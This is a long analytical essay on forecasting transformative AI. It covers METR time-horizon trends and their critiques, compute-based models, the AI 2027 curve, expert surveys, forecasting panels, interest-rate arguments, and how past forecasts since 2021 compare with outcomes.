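| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. With the revised tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

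A forecaster extends the trend by counting doublings. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings.

| Target horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait at 89 days each | Wait at 131 days each | Wait at 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 4 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months | 15 months | 22 months |
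| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 months | 30 months | 45 months |

Counted from spring 2026, the month-long horizon arrives between early 2027 and early 2028. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend to the same three targets, describes its dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace products. Requiring greater reliability lengthens the wait. Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon was about four hours, so a month-long horizon at that success rate was 5.4 doublings, or 16 to 35 months, away.

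### What the number leaves out

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. That is 3.6 doublings, slightly more than it takes to get from 16 hours to a working month. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and METR treats values above 16 hours on that set as unreliable. Lee concludes that the recent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

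*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that the time a task takes humans is generally a good guide to how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. A doubling of the time horizon inside that range therefore doesn't represent the same gain in ability as a doubling outside it. The best systems passed through the range between early 2023 and late 2024, so some of the change in pace around then may have come from the tasks rather than the systems.

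In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people and that its tasks are unrealistic. METR acknowledges the second point. Its tasks rarely involve other agents, scarce resources or costly mistakes, and a task that a computer can score leaves little room for judgment. The results are still evidence of progress, though Witkin suggests we learn almost nothing from them. A system that could not do tidy eight-hour tasks in 2024 but can in 2026 has clearly improved, although the length of the tasks it can do in a real workplace may be very different.

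In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used evidence published by two AI companies to calculate 80 percent horizons for research work of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure, which he adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, is 33 times shorter than benchmarks imply. Part of the gap was expected, since METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If the factor of 33 stayed constant, the horizon for research work would need five more doublings, or between 15 and 32 months, to reach the current benchmark level.

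Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI rose far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) give more support to extending the trend. Between March and October, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent. If a curve like METR's with b equal to 1 describes these tasks, the 50 percent horizon rose from about 50 minutes to nearly two and a half hours, doubling every four and a half months. Both findings could be right if agents improved mostly on longer tasks. Neither is very secure, because OpenAI's researchers may be giving agents different work than they did in March, and success depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs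 but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

In November 2026 METR extended its measurements again, evaluating public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But models did worse when the work required judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

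Nobody knows which horizon would amount to AGI, let alone transformative AI. Kwa and colleagues write that AGI will have an "infinite" horizon, meaning that it can complete tasks of any length. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so a forecaster must either choose a finite horizon or assume that the curve steepens. If the right horizon is between a working month and a forty-year career (about 80,000 hours), the range spans nine doublings. At METR's doubling times, that moves the date by two to five years, compared with 17 to 33 years for the range of compute requirements considered earlier. This advantage over hardware-based forecasts disappears if AI could do year-long software projects and still lack some other ability needed to transform the economy.

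### Index scores and revenue

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index deals with saturated benchmarks in another way. It gives each system an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, using the values that best fit all the known results. Because many systems have taken several of the same tests, an easy benchmark from 2023 and a hard one from 2026 can be compared on one scale. Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. By that rule, horizons would double every four months, which fits METR's recent trend.

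The index can therefore be used to estimate horizons that METR hasn't measured. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own version of it to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But this assumes that the conversion holds beyond the systems used to work it out. The index also covers only what benchmarks test, and no particular score means that transformative AI has arrived.

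Revenue avoids some of these problems, because customers pay for AI that is useful in their messy work. Lifland and colleagues use it as one way to estimate when AI will automate coding. A company that earns $20 billion a year and triples its revenue annually would pass $1 trillion in under four years and $50 trillion, close to half of world output, in about seven. Revenue of $50 trillion would be hard to reach without transforming the economy, which makes revenue a more direct measure of transformative AI than any test of programming. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers sign up, so it could grow rapidly for years while the underlying models barely improved. A shortage of chips would also hold revenue down even if demand kept growing, because a company needs chips to serve its customers.

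### How trend lines have done elsewhere

Researchers have tested this kind of extrapolation on other technologies, mostly using cost data. They usually compare the generalised form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year, with Wright's law, in which it falls by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles.

In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested such rules on 62 technologies by forecasting later costs from earlier ones. According to their results, as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law was close behind. Their results also showed that errors grew the further ahead the forecast was, typically by 2.5 percent a year on their logarithmic measure. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's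 law. When one rule was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how uncertain such a forecast should be, using data on 53 technologies. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

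K² × (τ + τ²/m),

where K² is the variance of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from not knowing the true slope. With six years of history, roughly what METR had in 2025, the two terms are equal for a forecast six years ahead. The typical error is then about three times as large as for a forecast one year ahead. By this standard, extending the time horizon trend by a year or two is reasonable and extending it to 2040 is mostly guesswork.

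Trend lines can also underestimate progress. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison of expert judgment and cost models for six energy technologies, in which all the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. AI progress also appeared to outpace forecasts in early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that the long-run trend in January implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her forecast to 24 hours to allow for faster recent growth, but by early March she considered even that much too low.

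These studies support extrapolation as a method, but they cover a favourable sample of technologies, since people tend to keep long records of those that continued to matter. The studies also measured cost in money, while AI forecasters have to rely on tests that they keep replacing.

Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast if total production grows by a constant percentage each year, because Wright's law then also makes costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Under those conditions, a forecaster can ignore production and do nearly as well. But if factories stop expanding, Moore's law predicts that costs will keep falling at the old rate, while Wright's law predicts that they will fall more slowly. Extending a graph of AI ability against dates similarly assumes that the inputs it leaves out, including compute, will keep growing as they have in the past.

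### The compute behind the calendar

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put numbers on this dependence. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms. Better algorithms, in turn, come from experiments, which also need compute. If algorithms improve at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is their quality and E is the compute used for experiments, their growth settles at λ/β times the growth of E. Assuming that training and experiments each take a fixed share of total compute, this gives

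growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute,

where γ is the percentage gain in horizon from 1 percent more training compute.

Because horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant. If so, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of horizons. If horizons doubled every 14 months instead of every 7, going from 16 hours to a working month would take almost four years instead of two.

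Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On a logarithmic scale, horizons rose with compute in roughly a straight line, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. Adjusting for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data improved the fit. They do not consider this evidence decisive because it covers only two families.

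They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. This moved the projected date for a month-long horizon at 50 percent success from 2029, on the simple trend, to 2033. At 80 percent success, the projected date was seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

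Horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month doubling trend used for those dates. If the month-long horizon arrives in 2027, as METR's recent doubling times suggest, a slowdown that begins in 2028 can't delay it, but could still delay year-long horizons, high reliability, and the wider effects that define transformative AI.

The acceleration is also a problem for the theory. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, a much shorter doubling time would require compute to grow much faster. METR investigated a similar acceleration at Anthropic in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR was confident faster scaling of training compute did not cause this. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI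 assistance, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. He adds that some of Anthropic's gains came from catching up with competitors.

Progress may depend on training compute even if compute did not cause the acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments rather than researchers limit algorithmic progress, which rules out rapid self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips. If AI can replace enough human research effort, as in Eth and Davidson's argument, their formula will overstate how much limits on compute delay progress. Kwa and colleagues expect these limits to slow the growth of horizons somewhat, with developers making up part of the loss by investing more in algorithms.

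A change in how developers divide their compute can alter the trend even while their total compute keeps growing. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, calculates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, takes up a sizable share of spending. Suppose a developer uses 1 percent of its compute for reinforcement learning and multiplies that amount tenfold a year while its total compute grows fourfold. After five years, reinforcement learning would need all of the developer's compute, and it could then grow only fourfold a year. Ord, who has written a series on AI and compute, also expects appreciable slowing from 2027. Someone who extends the 89-day doubling time for many years assumes that developers will find another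 source of growth when this one runs out.

### The AI 2027 curve and its replacement

The choice of curve can matter as much as the choice of inputs. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, together with a model that extended METR's trend to predict a superhuman coder. The model gave substantial weight to a steepening curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes d months, k doublings take

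10d × (1 − 0.9^k)

months. However large k becomes, the total never exceeds 10d, so the horizon reaches infinity at that point. With a first doubling of four and a half months, this takes less than four years.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued that neither theory nor METR's few data points justified the model's steepening curve. He drew several other curves that fitted the same history but led to very different dates. He also complained that the starting horizon had too little effect on the result. In the model's formula, ten doublings take 6.5d and twenty take 8.8d, so starting from a horizon a thousand times shorter delays the date by only about ten months if d is four and a half months. On a steady exponential, it would delay the date by 45 months. Titotal also noticed that a graph the team had circulated did not show the curve in the model.

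Eli Lifland, who had built the model with Nikola Jurkovic, accepted several of these points, including the one about the graph, but defended the steepening curve. He thought someone who can complete a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year project, whereas going from one hour to two may require more. If AI is ever to match people on tasks of any length, its horizon must also at some point grow faster than a steady exponential. These are decent reasons to expect the curve to steepen eventually, but they don't show that it had already begun to, or that each doubling should take 10 percent less time than the last rather than 2 or 20 percent less.

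The early evidence also does little to favour the steepening curve over steady doubling. On the steepening curve, the 80 percent horizon would reach four hours by the end of 2025. A commenter on tdo's page took GPT-5's 25-minute horizon in August as strong evidence against that, but Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, only a few months late. Steady doubling every 89 days from GPT-5's result would also have reached four hours by about May 2026.

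The AI Futures Project's later model, which forecasts the Automated Coder, ties the time horizon to effective compute instead of the date. A slowdown in chip supply therefore changes the forecast, which it would not have done in the calendar version. However, the model again depends on a hardware projection, and the shape of the curve is still in dispute.

The group's latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, relies less on horizons and more on METR's investigation of Anthropic. It combines METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before with METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Using the more exact figure of 1.9 times, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, times the old one. All the group's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher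 in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. A company would prefer such a system to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, put the chance of having one before 2029 at only 50 percent.

That is a large change to base on one year of data from one company. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and if AI's share stayed at 80 percent, its part would range from 1.2 to 2.6 times. Anthropic also had METR remove some of the most important evidence from the published report, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

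## What do surveys, forecasting panels and markets say, and how much depends on the question?

The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to outperform the best teams of human researchers in 2027. Larger and more varied groups mostly give later dates for the milestones they forecast. How much later depends partly on who answers and, to a surprising extent, on how the question is worded.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

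AI Impacts has asked researchers about high-level machine intelligence four times. Grace and colleagues and, for the latest round, Portfolio report these years for even odds:

| Survey | Respondents | All tasks (high-level machine intelligence) | Wait | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
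| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

(AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave its result as a wait of 37 years, so some sources put the date at 2059.)

The wait researchers predicted shrank by 27 years between the first survey and the last. Eight years passed between those surveys, so the predicted date moved 19 years earlier. Most of that change came between August 2022 and October 2023, the surveys before and after ChatGPT's release. In 2023, AI Impacts began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two, but this doesn't explain the jump because respondents from the new venues held similar views to the others.

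The predicted wait has fallen from 45 years to 18, which does not fit the old joke that AI is always about 20 years away. But predictions have clustered between 15 and 25 years for decades, so the latest date alone can't show whether researchers have learned something or just moved toward the usual prediction. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), a repost of a paper on a survey from 2012 and 2013, had already reported a median of around 2040 to 2050, though for an easier target.

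Forecasts for nearer milestones changed much less. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell by about a third. The same proportional drop would have brought a task eight years away nearly three years closer, but forecasts for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, 15 had later forecasts by 2023. Researchers may have had good reasons to change their minds mainly about the distant future, but part of the 13-year shift could reflect excitement about ChatGPT.

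The survey's response rate was 15 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. According to Grace's *FAQ*, the team tries to limit bias from nonresponse by writing to every author it can find, paying respondents, and giving the topic only as the future of AI progress. The team also checked who had not replied in 2023. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84 percent as likely as average to take part, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so correcting for their underrepresentation would make the survey's forecast earlier.

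The latest survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. Including more of them could change the forecasts a good deal. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. Company researchers see unpublished results, but they also have money and careers invested in rapid progress, so their answers would not necessarily make the survey more accurate. Grace thinks people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

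### One survey, several dates

The 2023 survey alone supports waits of anything from 17 to 93 years.

| What researchers estimated in 2023 | Implied wait for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| All tasks, giving a year for each probability | 17 years |
| All tasks, giving a probability for each year | 34 years |
| All tasks, both versions combined | 24 years |
| All occupations, both versions combined | 93 years |
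| Share of progress already made in their own area, extended at a constant rate | 19 years |

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the question about tasks or the one about occupations, so the 69-year gap between the answers (2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations) can't come from asking different kinds of researcher. Each respondent saw only one question, so nobody had to reconcile the two answers.

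The most likely explanation is still that the occupations question brings difficult jobs to mind, but this doesn't settle which date is better. Thinking about a surgeon may correct a careless answer, or it may make people picture hospitals and licensing instead of what machines can do. The occupations date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the tasks date hardly changed, so researchers do not seem to have a firm view of the occupations date.

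The other difference comes from whether people are asked for a number of years or a probability. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half estimated the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with a coherent forecast would give consistent answers to both questions, but the 50 percent point was about 2040 when respondents gave years and about 2057 when they gave probabilities. One possible reason is that people asked for the chance within ten years start from a small number, while people asked for a year start from a near date. The 17-year difference is larger than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but that shift is still real, because it also appears when Grace and colleagues compare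 only people who gave years.

To get a single date, the team fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averages the curves, and finds where the average crosses 50 percent. That date doesn't show how much the researchers disagree. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* presents an alternative analysis by Tom Adamczewski, who combined the questions about tasks and occupations. In his analysis, the median researcher gave full automation a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. The middle half of researchers put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1 to 60 percent. Surveying more people would make the average more precise but would not reduce this disagreement.

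High-level machine intelligence might not transform the world immediately. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of high-level machine intelligence arriving, and an 80 percent chance within thirty years. Transformative AI, if defined by its effects, could therefore arrive well after 2042.

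### Panels and forecasting sites

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median forecast for the year this happens is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

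People often quote 2050 without the "if". The experts also gave 2039 and 2065 as the years with a 25 and 75 percent chance, again assuming that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying each figure by 80 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. Even odds would then fall in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the medians of two questions need not belong to the same person.)

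The panel's definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. That is demanding, but in other ways the definition is easier to meet than high-level machine intelligence, which includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people. Definitions alone therefore can't easily explain why the panel's date is later than the researchers' 2042.

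The same panel expects large effects sooner than AGI. When the institute asked how AI would rank among technologies by 2040, experts gave an average chance of 24 percent that it would be comparable to agriculture and 11 percent that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. The total, 35 percent, is well above the roughly 20 percent they gave AGI by 2039. Part of the gap may arise because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, but the experts may also think that AI can transform the world before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.

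Asking forecasters what other forecasters will conclude can also cause confusion. An earlier question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later choose each description as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, then revised its report after comments on its *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the mistake. If a forecaster gives rapid progress a 25 percent chance and thinks everyone would recognise it, the most likely share of the panel choosing "rapid" is zero, not 25 percent.

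Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even knowing exactly what one expert thinks would therefore be little help in predicting another's forecast.

Metaculus, a site where anyone can forecast, gives much earlier dates for two easier targets. For the first, "weakly general AI", Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* requires a single system to do several things:

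- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person
- answer questions about ambiguous sentences
- do well on a school mathematics exam
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play

The second target, which the site calls "general AI", adds robotics and harder tests of knowledge and programming, as Longterm Wiki summarises it.

In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* showed a median of October 2027 for weakly general AI and July 2032 for a second target. By June 2026, the median for weakly general AI had moved to June 2028. Later readings that year ranged from September 2027 to August 2028 for weakly general AI and from November 2030 to October 2032 for the second target. In the earlier reading, the middle half of the probability for weakly general AI fell between September 2026 and November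 2029.

These dates depend on whether anyone runs the tests as well as on what AI systems can do. A company whose system could do everything on the first list might never try it on an old video game, and somebody has to organise the Turing test. A system could also pass every test and still be unable to do most jobs, so Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute can both be right even though their medians are about two decades apart.

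A poll by the news site Cybernews shows how much a looser definition of AGI can change the forecast date. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 percent said AGI already existed, another 24 percent expected it within two years, and 19 percent in three to five. Yet 52 percent said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 percent must have said both that a breakthrough is needed and that AGI exists or is at most five years away. The sample is small, and such a poll mostly shows how little people agree on what AGI means.

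### Growth and interest rates

Economists can accept that very capable AI will arrive early and still doubt that it will transform the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Ezra Karger and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists and skilled forecasters what would happen to the US economy. Even in the study's fast scenario, where AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected growth of less than 5 percent a year. That would be high by recent standards, but far below the tenfold acceleration that some forecasters use to define transformative AI. The economists disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

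Financial markets offer a forecast from people who lose money when they are wrong. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that markets were not expecting transformative AI within about 30 years, because long-term real interest rates (those left after subtracting inflation) were too low. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. In either case lenders would demand a higher rate. In a standard model, the real rate is

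r = ρ + p + θ × g,

where ρ is how impatient people are, p is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With ρ at 1 percent, θ at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, while growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

Interest rates are better at ruling out confidence than at ruling out a modest probability. Suppose people think there is a chance q that, before a 30-year bond matures, AI will make them so rich that the repayment hardly matters to them, or will kill them. The bond is then worth only about 1 − q times as much to them, and its yearly yield rises by

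−ln(1 − q)/30.

A 20 percent chance of AGI adds about 0.7 percentage points to real yields, a 50 percent chance adds 2.3, and a 90 percent chance adds 7.7. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds rose from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 to about 2.5 percent during 2025. If AI were the only cause of that rise, the chance of AGI would have gone up by roughly 25 percentage points. But government borrowing and central bank policy can easily move yields that much, so nobody can infer a probability of AGI directly from yields.

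Markets also may not have priced in AI at all. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 can bet against long-term bonds, but could lose money for years before other traders agree. The winnings would be worth little if AI made everyone rich, and nothing if it killed everyone. Chow and colleagues can reply that nobody has to place such a bet, because people who expect AGI could save less. This would raise rates only if enough wealthy savers expected AGI. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push rates down. If Karger's economists are right that growth would stay below 5 percent, rates would rise only slightly even if everybody expected AGI by 2030.

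Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. If traders had taken each release as a sign that explosive growth or extinction was closer, yields should have risen. The interest-rate argument is therefore decent evidence that investors as a whole were not confident of either outcome. It is much weaker evidence about whether they were right, or about AGI that leaves growth nearly unchanged.

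### How independent are the answers?

Large surveys seem to contain thousands of separate judgments, but respondents read the same news and use the same products. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.1, averaging n answers is only as good as averaging

n/(1 + 0.1 × (n − 1))

independent ones. The 1,714 researchers who answered the 2023 question about all tasks would then count for about ten.

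People also copy each other more directly. The background text of Metaculus's question about weakly general AI includes an earlier survey's findings, so forecasters can see them before giving their own dates. Anyone who cites the survey and Metaculus as two sources that agree is partly counting the survey twice.

Survey forecasts presumably also depend on hardware trends, since researchers rated the falling cost of computing as an important cause of past progress, but AI Impacts does not ask them what they expect that cost to do. The comments on Metaculus show only some of what its forecasters consider. In October 2025, on Anthony's (2020) question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the factor with the most votes was a Chinese war over Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips. A joke about an art school in Vienna came second, and the factors that explicitly mentioned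 export controls and computing contracts had no votes. Nobody could tell how far the site's median should move if the supply of chips stalled.

AI systems can now make good forecasts on ordinary questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that they do better than the public and about as well as active forecasters on Metaculus, but worse than the best forecasters. On ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with people, the median member of the public fell from second place to 22nd in the year to October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, estimated at the time that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026.

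AI models' skill at forecasting decades ahead is untested, because the outcomes are not known yet. Asking a model in 2026 to predict events from the viewpoint of 2000 would not be a fair substitute, because its training data covers what happened. Models may also be copying existing forecasts. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' question about human extinction or a similar catastrophe to 241 language models from 33 developers. The 10% in the title matches the median that researchers gave in the December 2024 survey, and Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, including published expert polls. If models answer questions about the date of AGI in the same way, asking hundreds of them would add almost nothing to the surveys in their training data.

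## Which forecasts made since 2021 came closest?

Most dates that researchers, panels and markets give for AGI are still years away, so nobody can score them yet. But since 2021 many of the same groups have also forecast what AI would do within a few years, and many of those forecasts have come due. Forecasters mostly underestimated progress on tests of AI ability. Their record outside the laboratory is mixed, as AI companies' revenue grew far faster than expected but the wider economy has hardly changed.

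### Contest mathematics, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The best known of the four benchmarks were MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from secondary school to professional level.

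When the forecasters made their predictions, the best MATH score was 6.9 percent. They expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3 percent, roughly what they had predicted for 2025. On MMLU they expected 57.1 percent, and the result was 67.5 percent. Both results fell outside their 90 percent intervals. Progress was close to the forecast in video recognition, and slower than forecast in recognising images altered to fool the system.

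The prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question, so the forecasters may not have tried very hard. However, Steinhardt had also paid around $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). AI's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3 percent on MATH, on the day the forecasting question closed. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have looked slightly too high instead of far too low.

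In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of benchmark accuracy for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that accuracy reached 69.6 percent on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and 86.4 percent on MMLU, at the 66th. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better than he did, and Hypermind's were again much too low on MMLU. Hypermind's median had at one point been 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2 percent.

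He made his MATH forecast by listing possible sources of improvement, such as better prompting and training on more mathematical text, and estimating how many points each might add. Most of these improvements happened, though he forgot that larger models would also learn from more data. On MMLU, scores rose mainly because GPT-4 was a bigger model. So even a successful forecast of test scores relied on developers using more compute.

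### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran in 2022 with 169 participants, including superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions that have resolved.

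Both groups underestimated AI on all four outcomes the institute highlights. AI experts had given the actual results a probability of 21 percent on MATH, 25 percent on MMLU and 44 percent on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. Superforecasters had given them 9, 7 and 20 percent. Both groups were furthest off on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Experts had put the chance at 8.6 percent and superforecasters at 2.3 percent. On the Brier scale, where 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the worst, the superforecasters' forecast scores 0.95, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

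Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

The institute also compared people with two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The result still suggests that forecasters should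 start from the trend and depart from it only with good reason.

### Hardware was no easier to forecast

If hardware trends were unusually predictable, forecasts about chips should have been more accurate than forecasts about what AI can do. The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, which Open Philanthropy (2023) commissioned, allows a rough check because it included questions on benchmarks, compute, research publications and economic indicators. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved.

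*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) finds that the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute and publications. It may have slightly overestimated the economic indicators too. When Prieto pooled all the questions, these errors cancelled out and the crowd looked unbiased.

The crowd's average log score was 0.7, meaning it gave the true value about 1.6 times as much probability as a uniform guess would. The average for comparable questions across Metaculus was 2.17, or about 4.5 times as much. A Metaculus employee replied that this comparison was unfair because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved. But within the tournament, questions with a longer gap between closing and resolving did not have clearly worse scores.

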